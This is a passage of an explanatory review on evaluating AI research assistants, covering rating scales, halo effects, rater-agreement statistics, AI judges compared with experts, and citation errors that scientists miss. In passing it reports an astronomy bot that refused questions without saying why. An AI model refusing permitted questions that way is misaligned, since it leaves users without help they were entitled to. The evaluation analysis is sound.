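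"Citation quality" can mean several things. The astronomers wanted relevant and recent references, but disagreed about how much weight the bot should give to a paper's citation count. One said it mattered most that the answer reported the cited paper correctly, and called a wrong summary of a relevant paper "in some ways more insidious". A rater can judge relevance and age from the reference, but has to open the paper to check the summary.

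Some forms are lenient about fabricated citations. In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained language models for scientific conversations with scores from an AI judge. On their 0-to-1 justification scale, an answer can get 0.5 even if its citations are hallucinated. But when they compared the finished models, they told a second AI judge to count invented or unverifiable references against an answer.

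Bulian and colleagues tested whether support from a source could be used as a measure of accuracy. Raters checked one to three key statements from each GPT-4 answer against paragraphs from Wikipedia. The correlation between this support and the accuracy score was 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't show that sourcing and truth are unrelated, because GPT-4 had selected the Wikipedia article, and a true statement would fail the check if the article was a poor match. But the check could not replace the accuracy rating. It also cannot detect omissions, since it covers only what the answer includes.

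Eight of the 11 astronomers judged how well the bot qualified its answers. They found that it often sounded confident when it was wrong, and that it refused questions without explaining why. In 77 per cent of their ratings of GPT-4's answers, Bulian and colleagues' raters said the answer failed to state a needed degree of certainty. Anyone can see whether an answer contains the word "may", but a rater has to know how settled the science is to judge whether it belongs there. According to the instructions, sometimes an answer need not mention uncertainty at all.

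### One score for several qualities

Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues gave their experts definitions of accuracy, depth, relevance and clarity, but published a single mean grade for each chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 8.41, Gemini second with 7.73 and GPT-4o third with 7.60. The grades don't show whether Claude made fewer mistakes, gave more detail or wrote more clearly. The researchers found the cause of GPT-4o's low grade on the case-study question by looking at its answer.

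Boscoe and colleagues also used one scale, which they called faithfulness. It combined factual accuracy, grounding in the retrieved documents, preservation of scientific context and the absence of unsupported claims. Five astronomers from one research group asked AquiLLM ten questions up to three times each and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The form had no description of what each number meant. The researchers relied on an understanding the group had developed over about a year of using the system.

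The study produced 141 rated responses, one without a usable score, and the mean was 3.80. Answers to four questions that required looking up a fact averaged 4.17, while answers to three that required comparing models, datasets or results averaged 2.97. The overall mean would therefore badly mislead a group that planned to use AquiLLM for comparisons.

The single scale also does not show why a score was low. One answer described a scientific trend correctly but gave the wrong value for the scatter and left out important conditions. In another, AquiLLM first stated that it could not find how a certain measure of brightness was computed, then gave an explanation that the documents did not support. On questions about survey channels, it sometimes assumed which astronomical survey the user meant, so its answer might be accurate for the wrong survey.

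The researchers could tell these cases apart only because every rating required a written comment. They recommend that other groups include one on their rating forms, since it takes little effort to add. Someone has to read the comments, though, which is easy with 141 responses but much harder with the 20,000 votes on a site like SciArena.

### How one quality affects the score for another

Separate scales don't guarantee separate judgements, sometimes because of how the scales are worded. Gaddipati and colleagues' AI judge scored clarity from 0 to 1. The top level was for answers that are "very clear and easy to understand, providing relevant and accurate information", and the bottom level was for answers with irrelevant or inaccurate information. The completeness scale has almost the same examples as the clarity scale. Both illustrate a score of 0.5 with a response that climate change "is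 influenced by various factors", without details.

These instructions make the clarity score depend partly on accuracy. An AI judge that followed them would lower the clarity score of a perfectly readable answer if it noticed an error. It might well miss the error, because Gaddipati and colleagues gave it a reference answer when it scored accuracy but only the conversation when it scored clarity.

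Even when a rating form is well worded, a rater may let one strong quality raise the scores for the others. Psychologists call this the halo effect. For example, someone who enjoys a well-organized answer may rate it highly for accuracy without checking its facts. The risk is probably greatest when the rater has little else to judge by.

The last column of Bulian and colleagues' table is consistent with a halo effect. Without critiques, raters gave GPT-4 nearly the same average score on seven of the eight qualities, from 4.32 for completeness to 4.74 for language. With critiques, the averages ranged from 2.21 to 4.38. Clarity fell by 0.23 points and completeness by 1.71.

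Raters without critiques may instead have judged each quality separately but missed most of the flaws. The critiques may also have pushed scores too low, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to express disagreement unless it fully agreed with the statement. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that a critique could convince raters of a fault that did not exist. They also tested raters who had seen critiques in earlier studies but had none this time. This group gave 4.63 for clarity, 3.86 for accuracy and 3.30 for completeness, so raters could separate the qualities without a critique in front of them. They may have learned from the earlier critiques what to look for, or only to be strict about the same things.

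The correlation between clarity and accuracy is 0.84 when calculated from Bulian and colleagues' average ratings for seven chatbots, all with critiques. This high figure depends on one old model, text-davinci-002, which came last on both. Without it, the correlation is −0.74, so the clearer of the other six models tended to be rated less accurate. ChatGPT had the highest clarity score, 4.56, but came fifth for accuracy with 3.48 and last for uncertainty with 2.05.

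Six models are too few to establish a general rule. Averages for whole systems also cannot reveal a halo effect, which arises when one person scores one answer. To look for it, an evaluator would need to compare each rater's scores for the same answer and know independently whether the answer was right. Otherwise, a high correlation between scores could just mean that good systems are good at several things.

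Bulian and colleagues found another sign that clarity can fall when accuracy rises. When they described the scoring criteria in GPT-4's instructions, its average rating rose from 3.77 to 3.92 for accuracy and from 2.72 to 2.97 for completeness, but fell from 4.34 to 4.24 for clarity and from 4.33 to 4.10 for style. These changes are small, and they would mostly have cancelled out in a single combined score.

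### Averages and minimum scores

Suppose raters score two answers to the same question from 1 to 5:

| | Clarity | Usefulness | Accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |

Answer A wins, although raters found serious problems with its accuracy. The errors may even have caused its high usefulness score, if raters found a confident false statement more helpful than a cautious true one.

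Giving accuracy more weight can reverse the result. If clarity and usefulness each count once and accuracy counts *w* times, A has 10 + 2*w* points and B has 7 + 4*w*, so B wins when *w* is greater than 1.5. Multiplying the three scores instead of adding them would still leave A ahead, by 50 to 48.

Giving accuracy the largest weight does not guarantee that a correct answer will outscore a wrong one, as CollabSciReM's scoring formula shows. Accuracy has a weight of 1.3, but the other seven qualities total 3.5. Before a small deduction for length, a wrong answer with full marks for everything else would score 3.5, while a correct answer with half marks for everything else would score 3.05 (1.3 + 1.75). A judge that followed the wording strictly would also take points off the wrong answer for clarity and completeness, but only if it recognised the error without the reference answer.

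Bulian and colleagues chose not to combine their eight scores, because the value of each quality depends on the application. Developers who have to choose one system still need a rule, and the obvious one is a minimum score for accuracy. If every answer must score at least 3 for accuracy, A fails however clear and useful it is, and only B remains.

The minimum score should apply to each answer. A system that scores 5 for accuracy on three answers and 1 on the fourth averages 4, but the three good answers don't help the user who receives the fourth. Averaging across raters can also hide errors. If three people rate an answer 5, 5 and 2, the average is again 4, but the third person may be the only one who found the error. If any rater gives a low score, someone should check the sources before the answer passes.

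This requires highly reliable ratings. Bulian and colleagues consider three raters enough to compare systems, but they do not recommend their set-up for judging individual answers, because raters did not agree well enough on specific faults. How strict a minimum is also depends on who applies it. If developers had required an average accuracy of 4 in that study, GPT-4 would have passed with 4.49 from the raters without critiques and failed with 3.67 from the raters who had them.

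A minimum accuracy score would also let through answers that are correct but say almost nothing, like the one the astronomer complained about. Developers would still need to compare the usefulness of the answers that pass. They could also set a separate minimum for completeness where an omission would be as harmful as a false statement.

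## How far do raters agree with one another and with AI judges?

A minimum accuracy score is a sound rule only if another qualified rater would score the same answer similarly. To test this, evaluators have two or more people rate the same answers independently and measure how often they agree. They use the same methods to test whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. Both results depend heavily on how evaluators count agreement.

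### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers and either pass or fail each one.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A fails | 4 | 1 |

The two raters gave the same judgement on 92 of the 100 answers, so their raw agreement is 92 per cent. But each rater passed 95 answers, and two people who each passed 95 per cent of answers at random would agree on 90.5 per cent of them. Both would pass 90.25 per cent (0.95 × 0.95) and both would fail 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05).

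Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Many researchers describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's labels, in which 0 or below is "poor", above 0 and up to 0.20 is "slight", and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary.

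Kappa is low despite the 92 per cent agreement because the raters rarely agreed on which answers should fail. Each rater failed five answers, nine different answers in all, and only one was failed by both. If a developer withheld every failed answer, switching from rater A to rater B would change four of the five answers withheld.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The two raters disagreed on 8 per cent of the answers. The disagreement expected by chance is about 9.5 per cent, which is how often two judgements drawn at random from all 200 would differ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.080/0.0955, or 0.16, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5.

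Expert judgements of scientific work can show the same contrast. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three biomedical experts answered multiple-choice questions about each of 24 papers on a virus and breast cancer. At least two of the three chose the same option 92 per cent of the time, but alpha was only 0.34. The 92 per cent is a generous measure because at least two of three people would always agree on a question with only two options.

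### When nearly every answer passes

Kappa would be much higher if failures were common. Suppose the two raters had both passed 46 answers and both failed 46, and each had still failed four that the other passed. Raw agreement would still be 92 per cent, but chance agreement would be only 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.84. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which examiners rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 88 per cent of the eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 shared ratings were "yes". Rebalancing the shared ratings to 27 and 26 raised kappa to 0.77.

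Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It matters for AI research assistants because raters give most of the assistants' answers good scores. Some researchers therefore prefer other coefficients, which have the same form as kappa but calculate *e* differently. Randolph's kappa assumes that every category is equally likely, so *e* is 0.5 for two categories and the coefficient for the 100 answers is 0.84. For Gwet's AC1 with two categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives *e* = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. With 95 per cent passes, *e* is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.91. Gwet's AC2 is a version of AC1 for rating scales and gives partial credit for near misses.

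Researchers have begun to use these coefficients to check AI judges. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 to compare human and AI judgements of search results, because relevant documents are rare and this pushes kappa towards zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on recommending legal documents, favours AC2 for the same reason and notes that skewed labels lower alpha as well as kappa.

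Their argument about stability is good. In the example of the 100 answers, if each rater still fails five but they share two failures instead of one, kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.37. If they share none, it falls to −0.05. A difference of one shared failure therefore moves kappa from one verbal label to another, while AC1 stays between 0.89 and 0.93.

But this stability can mislead, since AC1 is 0.89 even when the raters do not share a single failure. Agreement was also high in *From Judgments to Issues*, in which Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two tax-law experts score AI summaries of court decisions from 1 to 5. For the form of 28 summaries, the experts gave identical scores 78.6 per cent of the time, and AC2 was 0.98. The published averages imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two summaries a 4, and all the other scores were 5. The experts never marked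 down the same summary, so kappa works out at −0.11. The difference between a 4 and a 5 for form matters little, but a coefficient of 0.98 would be very misleading if the lower score meant a dangerous error.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains why no coefficient settles how far raters agree. Researchers derive "chance" agreement from an assumption, rather than an observation, about how people would rate if they had nothing real to agree on, and replacing kappa with AC1 changes that assumption. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that values of the two can't be compared and that the labels for kappa don't suit AC1. An evaluator who cares about rare failures should publish the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate any coefficient and see how many failures the raters shared.

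### Five annotators and six systems

Experts agree less often about research reports, which rarely get a simple pass or fail. The most thorough study of this, by Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (March 2026), examined whether experts share the preferences built into ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four measures: the share of necessary points it covers, the share of its paragraphs that address the question, citation precision and citation recall. The report's overall score is the average of the four.

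The researchers tested ScholarQA (from Ai2), Elicit, OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity, Storm, and a small model trained on question-and-answer pairs from an Ai2 system in public use. Annotators ranked reports from three of these six systems for each of 200 questions, which gave three pairwise comparisons per question and 600 in all. Two of the five annotators judged every set of reports.

The two annotators agreed on 55.0 per cent of the comparisons. Each comparison had three possible results (the first report wins, the second wins, or a tie), so random choices would match about a third of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement would give a Randolph's kappa of about 0.3.

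Many of the disagreements involved ties. Hwang and colleagues counted a tie against a non-tie as a disagreement, and they report that agreement rises to 82.9 per cent if such cases earn half credit. That figure is too high, because half credit for all of the remaining 45 per cent would raise agreement to only 77.5 per cent. Full credit could produce it. If they gave full credit, the annotators chose opposite winners in about 17 per cent of comparisons, and in most of their disagreements one annotator chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

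The AI judge's overall score matched the annotators' preferences in 51.6 per cent of comparisons, nearly as often as the annotators matched each other. On comparisons where both expert annotators agreed, it matched them only 62.4 per cent of the time. The judge's four separate scores matched preferences less often than the overall score did, ranging from 34.5 per cent for relevance to 47.3 per cent for coverage.

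The judge was better at ranking systems than at judging single reports. Hwang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau-b, a correlation between rankings that is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship. Tau-b was 0.40 for the ranking of the six systems and 0.25 for individual comparisons. A system's average covers about 100 reports, so many of the judge's mistakes cancel out.

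Much of the mismatch between the rankings came from Elicit, which the AI judge ranked second and the annotators ranked fifth. Excluding Elicit raises the correlation for systems to 0.70, and also excluding comparisons on which the annotators disagreed raises it to 1.00. Hwang and colleagues suspect that Elicit's presentation suffered when they put all the reports in one format to hide their origin. That is plausible, but they removed Elicit after seeing the results. The correlation is also imprecise, because it covers only six systems and changes this much when one is removed.

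Agreement also depended on how similar the systems were. When annotators compared ScholarQA, their first choice overall, with the small model trained to do the same job, their second, they agreed with each other 55.3 per cent of the time and with the AI judge 43.4 per cent. When they compared ScholarQA with Perplexity, which they ranked last, the figures were 73.1 and 83.7 per cent. An AI judge can therefore distinguish a good system from a poor one fairly well, but it is less reliable for choosing between two good versions of the same system, the choice developers usually face.

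A different AI judge would not have raised agreement with the annotators much. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreement ranged from 51.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 57.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Near experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to test whether the annotators would agree with the judge more if they knew the topics better. In the near-expert experiment, the four annotators who specialized in computer science each picked five existing questions close to their field, which gave 60 comparisons. In the deep-expert experiment, all five annotators each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, which gave 75 comparisons. In both experiments, the annotators rated the four qualities separately before ranking the reports.

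| What the AI judge's score was compared with | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score with the expert's preferred report | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Coverage score with the expert's coverage rating | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance score with the expert's relevance rating | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision with the expert's | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall with the expert's | 63.3% | 53.3% |

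The judge's overall score matched near experts better than deep experts. The correlation for individual comparisons was also higher with near experts (0.50) than with deep experts (0.25). Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot yet reproduce the judgement of someone who works on the topic. They suggest that deep experts may have more specific expectations of how thoroughly a claim should be supported, which would explain the lower figure for citation recall.

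The evidence for this conclusion is thin. With 60 and 75 comparisons, the difference of 7.7 points would have a margin of error of about 16 points if the comparisons were independent. The actual margin is wider because each ranking produced three related comparisons. The experiments also differed in other ways, since the deep experts judged different questions, included a mathematician, and saw reports from FutureHouse's Falcon instead of Elicit. On relevance, the judge agreed more with the deep experts.

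The results show more clearly that evaluators have to ask raters about a quality to measure it. The judge's coverage score matched near-experts' overall preferences only 25.0 per cent of the time, but their coverage ratings 58.3 per cent of the time. Someone who validated the score against preferences alone would have wrongly concluded that it measured nothing.

In a follow-up, the experts looked again at 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance. They could keep their own view, switch to the judge's after reading its reasons (where available), or call the difference subjective. Near experts and deep experts both kept their own view only 15 to 17 per cent of the time. Otherwise, near experts were more likely to switch, while deep experts generally called the difference subjective. The near experts may have learned something from the judge's reasons, or they may have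 deferred to a confident explanation they couldn't check.

### Why published agreement figures differ

Hwang and colleagues found less agreement between experts than most of the benchmarks in their survey that report it. The benchmarks with higher agreement are OpenScholar, DeepResearch Bench, ResearchQA and DeepResearchGym. The last three test systems that write long research reports on general topics. The lowest agreement figures come from *AnalyticsGPT* (Ly, Cheirmpos and colleagues, 2026), an Elsevier study of a system that answers questions about research performance, such as who the most cited neuroscientists at Oxford are.

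| Benchmark or system | Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |
| AnalyticsGPT | 2 | kappa 0.14 to 0.54 | kappa −0.07 to 0.20 |

The figures in this table depend partly on how agreement was measured and which systems were compared, so they don't rank the experts by how careful they were. The percentages include agreement by chance, which the kappas correct for. The treatment of ties alone can change a percentage by 20 points or more, as the figures from Hwang and colleagues show. Raters also agree more easily when systems differ greatly in quality, although DeepResearchGym compared seven systems and still has the highest kappa.

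In the AnalyticsGPT study, two specialists scored answers to 84 questions from 1 to 5 for coverage, coherence, verifiability and validity. Ly and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement as four times as bad as a one-point disagreement. Kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.34 for AnalyticsGPT and from 0.46 to 0.54 for a simpler system the researchers built for comparison.

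The same two people used the same form for both systems, so they probably understood the criteria equally well for each. AnalyticsGPT's scores were higher and closer together, which tends to lower kappa, as in the example of the 100 answers. Raters may therefore seem less reliable when a system improves.

### Whole answers or single sentences

How far raters agree can depend on what they are asked to rate. The best test of this is *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), in which six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions. Physicians had written a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written the rest. Three of the six rated each answer as a whole and, in a separate task, sentence by sentence, for up to six sentences. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa. The last column combines the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, so that one incorrect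 sentence makes the whole answer incorrect.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Rating answers sentence by sentence raised agreement on correctness but greatly lowered it on relevance. According to the researchers, this is because a rater can check a fact within a sentence, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Raters agreed poorly under both designs on whether an answer communicates risks, because judging this requires them to think of what the answer should have mentioned.

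The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. Correctness ratings in the sentence design were 0.98 out of 1 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for the physicians. Two raters who each randomly marked 97 per cent of sentences correct and the rest incorrect would reach a Randolph's kappa of 0.91 on a three-point scale. High agreement could mean that the physicians recognized the same errors, or only that they found very few.

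The design also affected which answers seemed best. When physicians rated whole answers, they scored correctness at 0.78 for other physicians' answers and 0.92 for GPT-4's. The gap disappeared in the sentence design. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length and polish for correctness, since the models' answers were longer.

Rating by sentence took almost twice as long as rating the whole answer, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. But rating only three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer, and those ratings correlated strongly with ratings of six. Both the time saved and the risk of missing the one sentence that is wrong would matter more for a research report, which can run to thousands of words, than for the clinical answers, which averaged fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

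### How AI judges differ from people

Bologna and colleagues also gave their instructions to GPT-4o. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though detailed instructions for rating sentences did not consistently help. They recommend using AI judges to supplement experts when money is short, but advise against replacing experts with them.

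Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers in artificial intelligence and language processing check 80 claims against excerpts from the cited sources, and compared their ratings with an AI judge's. The researchers and the judge agreed 69 per cent of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and 75 per cent of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85 per cent of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not. It was therefore more lenient on about 26 per cent of all the claims and stricter on about 5 per cent. Its citation recall, the share of claims judged fully supported, would therefore be about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers' for the same reports. Some of the disagreement was over confusing claims from Elicit, and without them agreement on full support rises to 75 per cent.

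Ly and colleagues tried to improve on a single judge with a jury of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The jury was much more lenient than the two specialists, and its kappa with them ranged from slightly below zero to 0.20. For two of AnalyticsGPT's four qualities, its kappa was exactly 0.0 with both specialists, which is what happens when a rater gives every answer the same score. These were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but adding judges does not help if they are all lenient.

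*Large language models in materials science* (Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can get the average score right but miss an important difference. Two language models each answered 20 questions about making graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, both with and without passages from a collection of 300 papers. Nine experts, who did not know which system had written each answer, scored the answers from 0 to 10 against reference answers, with three experts rating each one. GPT-4o scored the answers with the same instructions. The researchers also calculated two automatic scores. BERTScore compares the meaning of an answer with that of the reference, and RAGAS uses a language model to count how many of the reference's claims the answer contains.

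| Scoring method | Average score | Gain from retrieval, Gemini | Gain from retrieval, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.41 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| AI judge (GPT-4o) | 6.00 | Ranked retrieval lower | Almost none |
| RAGAS | 3.76 | 0.52 | 1.03 |

The AI judge's scores were closest to the experts' in average and spread, but they showed little of the improvement that retrieval made to the answers. RAGAS scores were far too low overall, but they reproduced the gains almost exactly. BERTScore averaged 5.89, but its scores were too close together to separate good answers from bad. With 20 questions, the half-point gain in the experts' scores for Gemini could be due to chance. Their one-point gain for Qwen is less likely to be, and the AI judge's scores showed little of that gain either.

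Before relying on an AI judge, a developer should therefore test it on the decision it will make. A judge can give a similar average score to experts and still make different decisions. If it will choose between two versions of a system, the developer should check that it picks the version experts prefer. If it will enforce a minimum score, the developer should check that it fails the answers experts fail.

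### Noise or different needs?

Experts may disagree about a report because one or both have made a mistake. On this view, the report has a true quality that raters judge imperfectly, and evaluators should reduce error with clearer instructions, smaller tasks and more raters. The physicians' greater agreement on single sentences supports this view, as does near experts' willingness to give up their own judgements of relevance.

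The experts may also want different things. Hwang and colleagues compared each annotator's preferences with their ratings of separate qualities. One annotator's preferences were closest to their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on citation recall. Background, organization and flow also mattered to differing degrees. The researchers conclude that the inconsistencies often reflect personal ideas of quality, not random noise.

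In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the biomedical experts' answers also overlapped little when they described a paper's methods and limitations in their own words, mostly because they raised different but compatible points. On the multiple-choice questions, only 4 of 336 cases contained directly opposite conclusions.

Neither explanation has decisive evidence. Hwang and colleagues based each annotator's profile on ten questions at most, so some of the apparent differences could be chance. A good test would be to have the same people rank the same reports again a few weeks later. The disagreement would be noise if one annotator's two rankings differed as much as the rankings of two annotators, and real if each annotator was consistent. Bologna and colleagues had their physicians assess six answers again, too few to draw a conclusion.

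In the meantime, it makes sense to handle disagreement differently depending on the quality being rated. Whether a source supports a claim is a question of fact, so if two raters disagree about it, someone should settle it by checking the source. Usefulness depends on the user, and an average can hide what users want. If half of a group always prefers one system's short overviews and the other half always prefers another system's thorough reports, each system has a win rate of 50 per cent, the same as if nobody could tell them apart. Evaluators should report results for such groups separately instead of training raters to agree.

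### Raters who agree and are wrong

When raters disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. In the example of the 100 answers, the eight disagreements mean at least eight of the 200 judgements were wrong, if each answer has one correct grade, pass or fail. Agreement does not show whether the raters are right. Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 would all stay the same if ten of the 91 answers that both raters passed contained an invented finding that neither detected.

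Raters may share an error because they had the same training, followed the same vague instruction or skipped the same sources. In two possible examples from the biomedical study, all three experts agreed that a paper helped to meet a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer, but a language model disagreed. The researchers found the model's reasoning valid and closer to the written definition than the experts' judgement. Their scoring still counted both model answers among the worst omissions because it used the experts' combined answer as the standard.

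AI judges can share errors too. The judges that Hwang and colleagues tested gave overall scores that correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, but none matched the annotators' preferences in more than 57.1 per cent of comparisons. In the biomedical study, the models' written answers were also more alike than the experts' were. Agreement from a second model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a person who has read the sources. To find out whether raters who agree are also right, evaluators need to test them on answers with known errors.

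## Which errors do experts miss, and what helps them find more?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues looked for errors that experts miss by asking scientists to judge answers about the scientists' own papers. They presented the study in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. If scientists miss an error in an answer about their own paper, other readers will probably miss it too.

### A list of 20 errors

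The research team included three scientists with 15 to 40 years of experience, a model developer and a specialist in human-computer interaction. Two of the scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers, five on aircraft noise and four on testing materials without damaging them. The team's own question-answering system retrieved sentences from the papers and passed them to Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model that could run on local computers.

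The scientists commented on each answer, and then they and the developer labelled the points in the comments. Of the 49 labels, both sides used 20, only the scientists used 15 and only the developer used 14. For example, the developer had labels for overlooked tables and figures, while the scientists had labels for vagueness and self-contradiction. This split does not prove that either side would have missed the other's errors, because both were labelling the scientists' comments, and four of the scientists' own labels were praise, such as "accurate" and "thorough".

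In three two-hour meetings, the team merged the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis of several papers, formatting problems and technical failures. Anyone could have checked some of the hallucinations, such as references to page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Recognising others required knowledge of the field. For example, in an answer about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of blade vortex interaction, then explained the wrong type of noise in consistent technical language.

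### What ten scientists noticed

Ten other scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of experience, then tested the list. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote twelve questions about them and judged the system's answers in a two-hour session. In the first part, they read the answers for the first time, thinking aloud and naming any faults they saw. In the second part, they used a checklist based on the list of errors. One item was to check whether every detail of a citation was correct, including the authors, year and title.

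| Error | Scientists who noticed it unprompted | Scientists who noticed it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Incomplete references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented or wrongly defined terms | 1 | 0 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

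The last column appears to count only scientists who had not noticed the error before. All ten noticed misinterpretations in the first part, and it would be odd if none saw any in the second.

Without prompting, the scientists were good at noticing when an answer misrepresented their work, but much worse at noticing specific kinds of invented material. Six remarked that the answers contained invented material in general, but at most three noticed each specific kind.

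Citation errors were the clearest example of what the scientists missed. Only one scientist set out to check citations, and another discovered by chance that the system had got their name wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists did not know language models invent citation details, and that checking them was too much work in a limited session. According to the table, eight more scientists found such errors with the checklist. The researchers identify only five of them in the text, though even five would be a large increase from one.

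### Checklist or second reading?

Every scientist read the answers freely before using the checklist, so by then they already knew what sort of mistakes the system made. A second reading can only add to the number who have noticed an error at some point, so the increase alone doesn't show that the checklist helped.

Comparing different types of error gives better evidence. If a second reading were the main cause, the scientists should also have found more of the other hallucinations they had overlooked. Nine of them had not yet noticed an invented number or a wrongly defined term, and none of the nine found one with the checklist, although it asked about both. The checklist therefore seems to have made the scientists check citations they had previously skipped. However, nobody established how many errors there were in all 120 answers, so there may have been few invented numbers to find.

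Without that total, the study cannot provide a detection rate. The table counts scientists who noticed at least one error of a given kind, and someone who found one invented citation may have missed five others. The researchers also did not count false alarms, cases in which a scientist marked correct material as an error.

The results come from ten people at one institution and a small, old model. Invented citation details are probably rarer in current research assistants that cite from retrieved papers. Looking up references still matters because a rater who doesn't will also miss cases where a real paper does not support the claim.

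### How expert must a rater be?

Few evaluators can recruit the source's author. Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed studies in which people judged machine-written text and found that only 28 per cent used domain experts, according to Martin-Boyle and colleagues.

The need for expertise depends on the error. One answer in the NASA study described a diffractive optic, which works by diffracting light, as relying on reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. A scientist in the field objected at once that none of these is how it works, but someone from another field might have found the explanation convincing. Detecting an invented publication year takes no knowledge of optics, and a careful non-specialist with a library catalogue could do it better than a hurried physicist.

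Time and a search engine do not easily replace subject knowledge. In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working towards a PhD in the question's field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

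Each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 25 per cent. If a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is

*s* = *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*)

Solving for *k* gives 12 per cent for the outsiders and 53 per cent for the experts. Half an hour of searching therefore helped outsiders settle only about one question in eight.

GPQA uses questions chosen to be too hard for non-experts, so a rater without subject knowledge should do better on ordinary questions. Its participants also answered questions rather than judging someone else's answers. But the two tasks are similar, because both require distinguishing a correct statement from plausible wrong ones.

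GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA's 198 hardest questions when the test came out, and later models score much higher. A rater outside their own field may therefore know less about a question than the assistant whose answer they are judging.

### Errors in expert-approved answers

Expert approval can also mean little if the experts did not check carefully. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions that experts around the world had written to be hard for the best language models. FutureHouse, a company that builds literature research agents, then audited the official answers to the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions.

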